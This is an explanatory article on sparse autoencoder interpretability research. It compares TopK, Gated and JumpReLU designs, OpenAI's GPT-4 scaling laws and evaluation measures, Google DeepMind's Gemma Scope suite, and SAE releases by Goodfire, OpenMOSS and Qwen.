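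At 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU for the same L0 and was about as good as Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs, designed by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compute which latents are active separately from how active they are. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. TopK also did best when the team put each SAE's reconstructions back into GPT-2 small and measured how well the model predicted text. The results on GPT-4 were similar, although the team was less confident in those runs.

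The main drawback of a TopK SAE is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or a technical term with several meanings. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not the best allocation and would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token. A TopK SAE also overfits to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues changed k after training, in the first version of the paper, the error improved slightly above the original k but became much worse at higher values. Adding a second loss term during training, with four times as many active latents and one-eighth of the weight, fixed this but made the SAE slightly worse at the original k.

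### Keeping latents alive

Dead latents are a particular risk with TopK. A latent whose score is never among the k highest has no effect on the reconstruction, so training to reduce reconstruction error doesn't change it, and it can stay dead indefinitely. Gao and colleagues used two remedies.

OpenAI's team started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent has one direction that the encoder uses to detect it and another that the decoder uses to rebuild the input. At first the two directions are parallel, so a latent scores high on the vectors that its own direction can help to rebuild. Training can then change the two directions independently. Anthropic's team adopted the same starting point at around the same time.

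The other remedy is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a task of their own. For each activation vector, the method takes the error that the main reconstruction leaves, e = x − x̂. It then selects the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build an approximation ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

Dead latents therefore learn to represent whatever the live ones miss, and some become useful enough to enter the top k. The extra term adds only about 10% to training compute. It resembles ghost grads, a method Anthropic described in January 2024.

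With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 were dead. Without them, the share reached 90% in a test on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers did not report a GPT-4 dictionary of the same size trained without the remedies. The GPT-2 small test is still good evidence that the remedies work, because the researchers changed only the training method in that test.

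OpenAI's dictionary had about 15 million live latents, compared with Anthropic's 12 million in a dictionary twice the size. This is more efficient, but a live latent is not necessarily meaningful. The auxiliary loss trains any latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens to reconstruct the remaining error. This probably makes it harder for latents to represent extremely rare concepts, which safety researchers might especially want to find.

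### Two ways of scaling

Gao and colleagues studied how the lowest error for a given amount of compute, L(C), falls as compute increases, and how a dictionary's error after training has converged, L(N), falls as the number of latents increases.

For L(C), they followed Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, the part of Anthropic's April notes that also guided the Sonnet runs. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI held sparsity fixed and measured only reconstruction error. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

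L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

where C is the compute for training the SAE as a fraction of the compute for pretraining GPT-4. A ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute gives an error of about 0.31, and a hundred times as much gives about 0.24. The smallest SAEs did not fit the curve.

The team called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, even though it is standard for language models. A language model is useful for its predictions, so it makes sense to get the best predictions for a given amount of compute, even if that means stopping training early. An SAE is useful for its latents rather than its reconstructions, since the original activations are already available. A wider dictionary also selects its k latents from a larger set, so it can reach a lower error than a smaller dictionary while its latents are still poorly trained.

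L(N) avoids the problem of stopping early, so it gives the lowest error the training method can reach at each size if compute doesn't matter. In practice, Gao and colleagues would choose an amount of training somewhere between the two. The best learning rate for L(N) was about a quarter of that for L(C). The highest learning rate at which training converged fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents.

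The number of tokens T needed for convergence grew more slowly than the dictionary:

T ∝ n^0.65 for GPT-4

T ∝ n^0.6 for GPT-2 small

For GPT-4, a dictionary with ten times as many latents needs about 4.5 times as many training tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to latents times tokens, so it rises about 45-fold.

The team expected this trend to break at some point because latents would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. Each token activates k latents, so the average latent is active on kT/n tokens during training. With T growing as n^0.65, that number falls by more than half each time the dictionary grows tenfold. The measured exponent may also underestimate how many tokens are needed to learn rare concepts. A rarely active latent contributes little to the average error, so the error can level off while many rare latents are still poorly trained.

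The team found that larger language models were harder to decompose. In the GPT-4 series, with k fixed at 32, a larger model needed a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error, and its error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### Error as a function of size and sparsity

Gao and colleagues also fitted one formula for the error at convergence that includes both the number of latents n and the number of active latents k. For GPT-4, using natural logarithms, it is

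L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term falls as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n, so it sets a floor that no increase in dictionary size can remove. If k is 32, ln k is about 3.47 and the formula simplifies to

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^−0.163 + 0.20

For a dictionary with 2²⁰ latents (about a million), the first term is 0.157 and the floor is 0.199, for a total of 0.36. With 2²⁴ latents (about 17 million), the first term falls to 0.100 and the total to 0.30. The table also includes a smaller dictionary and a higher value of k.

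| Latents | Falling term, k = 32 | Floor, k = 32 | Total, k = 32 | Total, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 (2²⁴) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With 32 active latents per token (k = 32), it takes about 70 times as many latents to halve the part of the error that falls as the dictionary grows. Raising k lowers the error with far fewer latents in total. The formula predicts a lower error for a dictionary with a million latents and k = 128 than for one with 17 million latents and k = 32. The error also falls faster with dictionary size when k is higher, because the exponent on n, the number of latents, changes from −0.163 at k = 32 to −0.221 at k = 128. But at k = 128, people have four times as many latents to interpret on every token as at k = 32.

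The formula applies only when k is small compared with the length of the activation vector, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that length. The dictionaries in the published plot of the fit appear to have tens or hundreds of thousands of latents, so the values for 2²⁰ and 2²⁴ latents are extrapolations. The 16-million-latent run stopped before convergence, so it could not confirm them.

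The law also comes from a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version without the floor to each layer of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. The exponent varied considerably with depth, from low values in the middle layers to a peak about five-sixths of the way through, where it was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that OpenAI found for GPT-4 at k = 50. If GPT-4 has a similar profile, OpenAI happened to choose a layer where larger dictionaries help more than they would in the middle of the model. These exponents are rougher than OpenAI's, because most layers had SAEs of only two widths and Google had trained SAEs of different widths on different amounts of data.

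### What the floor may mean

Gao and colleagues included a constant term in both L(C) and L(N) because the equations fitted the data much better with it. The term implies a floor on the loss, which they had not expected. A language model's loss has a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly, but an infinitely large SAE could copy its input without error.

The size of the floor is uncertain. The L(C) formula gives 0.09, while the joint formula gives 0.20 at k = 32 and about 0.16 at k = 512, the largest k in the fit. SAEs that stop training early cannot have a lower floor than converged ones with the same k, so at least one estimate must be wrong unless the L(C) runs used far more active latents. This problem is common when researchers estimate constants by extending a curve well beyond the data.

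The team's explanation was that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to completely random. To test the random extreme, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. With n latents, the error fell only as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. Halving the error on noise would therefore take about 33 million times as many latents. Some noise in GPT-4's activations would make the error appear to level off at any SAE size a lab could train, even though it would still be falling very slowly.

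In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what SAEs fail to reconstruct, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the best linear map from each activation vector to the SAE's error on it. This map predicted about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. They called the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given L0. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly.

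One would expect a constant nonlinear error to produce a floor. Compared with linear error, it also seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. A better search for the active latents lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, which suggests that the encoder is not the main cause of nonlinear error.

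Results on Gemma are some evidence that the floor includes information GPT-4 uses, which would make it matter more for interpretability than noise the model ignores. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Both parts improved its predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the model was using information in the nonlinear part too. The experiment does not show what form that information takes. Some of the nonlinear error may also come from the SAE itself, since that error depends partly on the SAE's output.

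Curvature is another possible cause. If the activations at a layer lie near a curved surface, an SAE with a few active latents can only approximate that surface with flat pieces, and the error grows with the curvature. Zaher and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On the curved ones, the number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell with dictionary size, while curvature was the best predictor of the error that remained in the largest dictionary. In the Gemma models, the researchers could estimate a floor at only six layers. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and more dimensions had higher floors.

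Curvature would be a more serious problem than noise, because the shape of the surface could be part of how the model represents a concept. But it would not necessarily produce a true floor. An SAE might keep lowering the error by adding latents that only subdivide a curved feature, as in the model by Michaud and colleagues. Zaher and colleagues also did not establish that the error would remain in an infinitely large dictionary. The experiments so far support noise and curvature as possible causes, but none measured what makes up the floor in GPT-4.

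OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the paper, suggested that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents. If the joint formula held that far, the floor would keep the error at about 0.22 for a dictionary with a trillion latents and k = 32. Such a dictionary could contain a latent for every nameable concept and still miss about a fifth of the variance in the activations.

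### Measuring whether the latents are any good

A low reconstruction error does not make latents useful, so Gao and colleagues proposed several other measures. They applied only some of these to GPT-4.

| Measure | What it tests | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations | Yes | Yes |
| Probe loss | Whether single latents match 61 known concepts | Yes | Yes |
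| N-gram explanations | Whether simple text patterns predict when a latent fires | Yes | No |
| Ablation sparsity | Whether removing a latent affects only a few possible next tokens | Yes | No |

Replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions increased its downstream loss. For a fixed L0, this increase fell as a power law as reconstruction error fell. With reconstructions from the 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

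For the probe test, the team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a speech in the European Parliament, deciding whether a Wikidata entry describes a living person, recognizing text that GPT-2 wrote, and detecting phrases like "social security". For each task, the team fitted a simple classifier to each latent and kept the one with the lowest loss, then averaged these lowest losses over the tasks. A classifier that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

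The latents scored better than single entries of GPT-4's residual stream, which scored 0.60. Their scores also improved during training, although training did not use the labels. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, latents that matched the tasks began to develop after about 10 billion tokens. On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally scored better, while raising k improved scores at first and then worsened them.

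This is good evidence that training produces latents for some familiar concepts, and the test takes little compute. But single entries of the residual stream are a weak baseline, because under the linear representation hypothesis a concept need not line up with any one of them. A larger dictionary also gives the search more latents to choose from, which could account for some of its advantage. Gao and colleagues described the measure as noisy and acknowledged that it depends on strong assumptions about which features a model should have. A dictionary could do well on all 61 tasks while missing most of what GPT-4 represents.

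The n-gram test addresses a weakness in automated interpretability, which can reward explanations that are too broad. In earlier OpenAI work on neurons, one neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that simply predicted activity on every "stop" still got a high score. It had good recall, because it covered nearly all the cases where the neuron fired, but poor precision, because it also covered many where the neuron didn't. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. Checking precision with GPT-4 as the judge was too expensive, so the team used an improved version of an older method called Neuron to Graph:

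1. Take up to 16 passages on which a latent fires.
2. Shorten each passage from the beginning until only the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more is left.
3. Replace individual tokens with padding to see which ones matter, and turn the others into wildcards.
4. Test the resulting patterns on new text for precision and recall.

These explanations varied widely in quality. In the first version of the paper, Gao and colleagues showed one latent whose patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another for which both were about 0.05. Explanations generally worked better for dictionaries with more latents and lower k. Compared with ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar L0, TopK SAEs had over 1.5 times the recall and slightly lower precision.

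The team then replaced every latent's activation in GPT-2 small with the value that its patterns predicted. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token, but the replacement still lost most of what the SAE had captured. This suggests that simple text patterns account for little of what the latents do. The latents may still have meaning, since the method can describe only short patterns of tokens.

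The ablation test starts from the idea that a meaningful latent should affect only a few of the model's possible next tokens. The team removed one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary, at that position and the following ones, 16 positions in all. After subtracting the median change at each position, it calculated

(L₁/L₂)²

where L₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If removing a latent changed m scores by the same amount and left the rest alone, the result would be exactly m. The measure can therefore be read as an effective number of affected tokens.

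Removing a latent affected 10 to 14% of the possible scores by this measure, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues considered the latents' effects sparse. The improvement is large, but GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 10% is still an effective 5,000 tokens at each position, far more than a handful of words.

These measures generally improved with larger dictionaries, but no single number of active latents, k, was best for all of them. Raising k made the n-gram explanations worse but the ablation effects sparser. When k reached 512, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, many latents became active on a large share of tokens, the probe scores got worse, and the ablation effects became less sparse. A lab therefore has to choose k based on which measures matter most to it.

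### What the GPT-4 dictionary contained

Most of the evidence about what GPT-4's latents mean comes from people reading examples. The researchers tended to find more complex latents in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small, including some that fired on the same concept in several languages and others that fired on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. OpenAI highlighted a latent for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

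Most of the latents in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable to the team, even when it looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones. In GPT-4, however, a large fraction of random activations did not fit a single meaning well. Some latents had no visible pattern, and others also fired on text unrelated to their apparent concept. The n-gram and ablation tests covered only GPT-2 small, whose latents already looked cleaner. Gao and colleagues thought that better methods, more latents and more training data might solve the problem, but they had not shown this.

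The paper has no counterpart to Anthropic's steering experiments on Sonnet. The team tried steering on GPT-2 small, using a dictionary of 131,072 latents, and quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. Setting the profanity latent to negative values made the model swear much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. OpenAI said it hoped to use latents to monitor and steer frontier models such as GPT-4, and planned to test this.

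OpenAI released its training code and a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, it released a website where anyone could look up latents and read passages that activated them. Outside researchers could judge whether a latent's examples seemed to have something in common, but without access to GPT-4's activations, they could not run new text through the SAE or test what a latent did.

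## What did Google DeepMind and other developers build?

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for other researchers to use. It trained them on Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders could experiment on the latents. They couldn't do this with the SAEs from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had each studied one layer of a closed model. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs, a new design that Google DeepMind researchers had published earlier in July. They had published another new design, Gated SAEs, in April.

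Google's flagship model, Gemini, is closed. The Gemma 2 models are open and smaller, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published any SAE trained on Gemini, in 2024 or since. It has published work on a different tool, probes, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and a Google team has added some probes to the production model. The results below are therefore evidence about SAEs on mid-sized open models, and do not show how well SAEs would work on Gemini.

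### Gated SAEs

The L1 penalty helps a standard SAE choose which latents to use, but it also shrinks the activations of the ones that stay on. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder in two so that the penalty would affect only the choice. A gate gives each latent a score g, and a separate calculation gives it a magnitude m:

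g = G(x − b) + c₁

m = M(x − b) + c₂

z = ReLU(m) where g > 0, and 0 elsewhere

G and M are learned matrices, and b, c₁ and c₂ are learned offsets. To avoid doubling the size of the encoder, the team made each latent's row in M equal to its row in G multiplied by a learned positive number. Learning the two matrices separately gave slightly worse results.

The gate is difficult to train because it is either open or shut. A tiny change to G usually leaves every gate as it was, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust G. The team therefore trained the gate using its scores before the on-off step:

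loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_g‖²

Here x̂_g is the reconstruction that the decoder would produce if the positive gate scores were the activations. The L1 term pushes these scores down, while the last term keeps them high for latents that help reconstruct the vector. The last term can change the gate but not the decoder, so that shrunken scores don't distort the dictionary. When the researchers let it change the decoder too, the SAE performed worse.

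The extra reconstruction adds 50% to the compute for each training step, so the team compared Gated SAEs with standard ones that had 50% more latents. They tested Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. At many of the sites they tested, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs to preserve the model's predictions equally well.

Gated SAEs also removed the shrinkage, but this explained only a small part of their advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard SAE and learned new scales and offsets for its activations, which corrected the shrinkage without changing its directions. Most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained, so the new training method must also have found better directions. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about TopK.

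The evidence that gated latents were easier to understand is weaker. In a blinded study, raters judged 342 latents from the two larger models as interpretable (scored 2), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that they were at least comparable in interpretability.

### JumpReLU SAEs

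Because its two matrices share directions, a Gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept the threshold and dropped the rest of the gate. If s is a latent's score from the encoder and θ is its threshold, then

JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

For example, suppose a latent scores 5 when its feature is present, but interference from other features gives it a score of 1 when the feature is absent. ReLU would keep both scores, so the latent would often be active when its feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's offset by 1 would remove the false activation but also reduce the correct one from 5 to 4. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 would remove the false activation and leave the 5 unchanged.

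The loss penalizes the number of active latents directly:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries of z that are not zero. An activation of 5 costs the same as an activation of 0.5, so the penalty gives the SAE no reason to shrink either.

The threshold has the same training problem as the gate. On any one token, moving θ slightly almost never changes which latents are active, so the slope of the loss is zero. But the loss averaged over many tokens does change smoothly, because a higher threshold turns the latent off on a few more of them. The slope of this average is

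p(θ) × (I − λ)

where p(θ) is how densely the latent's scores are packed around the threshold, and I is the average increase in squared error from turning the latent off when its score is right at the threshold. If I is greater than λ, the latent is worth its cost there, and training lowers the threshold. If I is smaller, training raises it.

Gemma Scope scaled the activation vectors so that their average squared length was 1. One group of SAEs used λ = 0.0006, so a latent at its threshold had to reduce the squared reconstruction error by about 0.06% of that average squared length to be worth keeping active. In this group, SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B had an L0 of about 50.

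Training has to estimate the slope from a limited batch of tokens, on which no score will fall exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore used all the scores in a narrow window of width ε around θ. When the training software works backwards through the SAE to calculate slopes, it replaces the true slope of zero with an artificial one:

- for JumpReLU, −θ/ε inside the window and 0 outside it
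- for the count of active latents, −1/ε inside the window and 0 outside it

This trick is called a straight-through estimator. The team proved that averaging these artificial slopes over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the formula above. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few scores fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. The researchers found by trial that ε = 0.001 worked well across models and layers.

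In a JumpReLU SAE, the penalty on the number of active latents changes only the thresholds. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder directions only to improve the reconstruction, as in a TopK SAE. But a JumpReLU SAE can use more latents on a complicated token than on a simple one, which a TopK SAE cannot, and it doesn't have to sort the scores to find the highest k. A lab can still target a particular L0 by penalizing the difference from that target instead of the count itself.

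Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than Gated SAEs, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. They called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" on existing methods and cautioned that the main comparison covered only one model.

Some JumpReLU latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. TopK SAEs have the same problem, while Gated SAEs have fewer such latents. These frequent latents made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. But 80 latents that each fire on at least 10% of tokens would average at least eight active latents per token, so they could still be a noticeable part of what a researcher has to read.

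The three designs were about equally interpretable. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs and found no clear winner. In a larger test of automated interpretability, Gemini Flash, a fast version of Gemini, scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Differences between the designs were small compared with those between latents. This test was fairly lenient, because the model made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions. Even an SAE with random weights scored clearly above zero, though much lower than the trained ones.

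### What Gemma Scope contains

Researchers need latents for every step to follow a calculation from one layer of a model to the next. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of the two smaller models: the output of the attention block (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both.

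| Model | All three sites in every layer | Residual stream at selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,384 and 65,536 latents | 32,768 to 524,288 at layer 12; about 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,384 and 131,072 latents | 32,768 to 524,288 at layer 20; about 1 million at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | 131,072 at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
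| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | None | 16,384 and 131,072 at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

For each combination, the team released several SAEs with different values of L0, for a total of more than 2,000. Counting only one SAE per combination, the suite has more than 30 million latents, roughly as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary. Many of these latents probably overlap, since neighbouring layers can represent the same concept and SAEs of different sizes share a layer. The suite is much broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's work, but its individual dictionaries are much smaller.

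Google DeepMind trained the smallest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data for the first Gemma models. The whole project used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

Google DeepMind released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, along with a tutorial and an interactive website. Google DeepMind (2024) said in its announcement that it hoped researchers would use the suite to apply techniques from small models to modern ones, and to study problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Lieberum and colleagues listed open questions, including whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) later extended the suite to the newer Gemma 3 models.

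### How well the Gemma Scope dictionaries worked

Lieberum and colleagues mainly evaluated the SAEs by the increase in downstream loss, a measure OpenAI had also used. They calculated it on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each and published most of the results as curves. An outside paper, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), gives some exact figures for the reconstruction error of SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, tested on Wikipedia text. The SAE left 23% of the variance unexplained with 38 latents active per token and 19% with 76, so doubling the number of active latents removed only about a sixth of the error.

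SAEs on the residual stream had about the same relative error as those on the MLP and attention outputs, but they worsened the model's predictions more. This is probably because later layers depend on the residual stream for everything the earlier layers computed, while a single MLP or attention block adds only a small part of that.

Reconstruction error also depended on a token's position. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, it was close to zero for the first few tokens and then rose quickly. It levelled off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and more gradually for the residual stream. If GPT-4 behaves similarly, the errors OpenAI measured on 64-token contexts are lower than they would be on long documents.

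The SAEs' performance also varied with the type of text. They did best on mathematics problems, perhaps because these are formulaic, and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the training text was mostly English. An SAE can therefore perform well on average but poorly for a particular use, such as monitoring conversations in Finnish.

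Wider SAEs gave better reconstructions at the same L0, and their latents fired less often, as expected if the latents were more specific. But the team warned that a wider SAE may spend some of its extra latents on common combinations of features that a smaller one already has. It trained the series with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 latents so that others could investigate this.

The suite also includes transcoders for the 2B model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, which helps trace what the MLP computes. These transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did, the opposite of an earlier result on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the larger model, the JumpReLU design or a mistake in one of the implementations.

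### Do base-model dictionaries work on a chat model?

Most of Gemma Scope covers base models, which have learned only to predict text. Products use chat models, which are trained further to act as assistants. If an SAE trained on a base model also works on the chat version, a lab does not need to train a new SAE every time it fine-tunes the model. Anthropic had relied on a similar kind of transfer when it trained SAEs on ordinary text and used them to decompose a chat model's activations.

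Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work on its chat version. They had the chat model write 1,024 replies to prompts from Gemini's fine-tuning data, then used those replies to compare the base-model SAEs with SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations. Replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions from the base-model SAEs worsened its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from the chat-model SAEs. The gap in reconstruction error was larger.

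The team's tentative explanation was that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features. It may also add some chat-specific features that the base-model SAEs would miss but that have little effect on next-token prediction. Missing them would be a problem for safety work, because a feature involved in refusing a request could matter a great deal on a few tokens and hardly affect the average loss.

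The comparison was also an easier test for the base-model SAEs than it sounds, because the chat-model SAEs had not trained on real conversations. They had trained on the same ordinary documents as the base-model SAEs, with the chat format's markers for a user's message and a reply placed around them. SAEs trained on real conversations might have beaten the base-model ones by more. On users' messages, as opposed to replies, base-model reconstructions sometimes improved the chat model's predictions. The researchers thought this was because fine-tuning does not train a model to predict what users write. Loss on users' messages is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has captured what the chat model does with them.

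### Other developers

Later in 2024, the Chinese research group OpenMOSS released Llama Scope, a similar suite for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Its 256 dictionaries cover every layer, and each has about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Llama Scope uses a version of TopK and was trained on SlimPajama, a public dataset. Outsiders can therefore obtain both the model and the training text, whereas Google has not released the text used to train Gemma Scope.

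Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked on much larger open models but usually on one layer of each. In December 2024 it offered access to Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE attached, and in January 2025 it released the weights of that SAE and of another for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives an L0 of 121 for the larger model and 91 for the smaller. The file size in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* implies about 65,000 latents for the 70B model. Goodfire trained both SAEs on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Before release, it removed dead latents and latents it considered harmful, which together made up about 30% of the latents in the 8B SAE and 3.5% in the 70B SAE.

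In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam et al., 2024), Goodfire steered the model to talk like a pirate while explaining the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.6, the style had changed and most facts were still correct. At 1, many facts were wrong, and some distances and speeds had turned into nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the language model grading the answers still gave them high scores. Steering can therefore damage abilities unrelated to the chosen latent, and an automated grader can miss the damage. McGrath and colleagues also found that smaller, sparser dictionaries were better for steering, but they expected larger ones to be better for classifying text, so one SAE may not suit both uses.

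In 2025, Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The mathematics SAE has 28,672 latents, of which 128 are active on each token, according to the settings in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering failed at the very start of R1's reasoning and worked only after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". It also reports that when the researchers turned some latents up too far, the model went back to its normal behaviour before eventually becoming incoherent. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically.

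Goodfire later trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter Chinese model. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer overnight. It also demonstrates steering the model's reasoning, but does not announce a release of the SAE.

Among Chinese developers, Alibaba's Qwen team has done the most extensive published work on its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released 544 SAEs, covering every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each SAE has about 32,000 to 128,000 latents and uses TopK with 50 or 100 active latents. The team adopted OpenAI's auxiliary loss and had almost no dead latents at the end of training. Six of the seven models are base models, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* adds SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, trained on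 public text.

Qwen-Scope is unusual because its developers tried using SAEs to improve the models. Qwen models sometimes switch to Chinese in the middle of an English answer. In one such case, the team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. The researchers then added a term to the fine-tuning loss that discourages latents like this one, so that the model would learn not to switch. They also steered models into repeating themselves endlessly to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones.

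These later projects studied larger models than Gemma Scope did, but their dictionaries were no larger. The mathematics SAE for R1 has less than a thousandth as many latents as Anthropic's largest SAE for Sonnet. OpenAI found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so an SAE of this size probably captures only a small part of what R1 represents. It may still be enough to steer some behaviours. As of late 2026, the dictionaries that Anthropic and OpenAI trained in 2024 remain the largest in this comparison.

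| Developer and model | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Training text | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude 3 Sonnet | One, in the middle | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | Similar to pretraining data; amount undisclosed | Paper and a 24-hour demonstration |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 | One, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | Paper, code and a website for viewing latents |
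| Google DeepMind: Gemma 2 | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B | 16,384 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens each | Weights |
| OpenMOSS: Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,000 and 128,000 | SlimPajama | Weights and code |
| Goodfire: Llama 3.3 70B | One (layer 50) | About 65,000 | A million chatbot conversations | Weights, with some latents removed |
| Goodfire: DeepSeek R1 | One (layer 37) | 28,672 (mathematics SAE) | Reasoning and mathematics data | Weights and examples |
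| Goodfire: Kimi K2 Thinking | One | Undisclosed | 3 billion tokens | Description and demonstration |
| Qwen team: seven Qwen models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | Qwen's own pretraining data | Weights |

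## How much compute did the dictionaries use?

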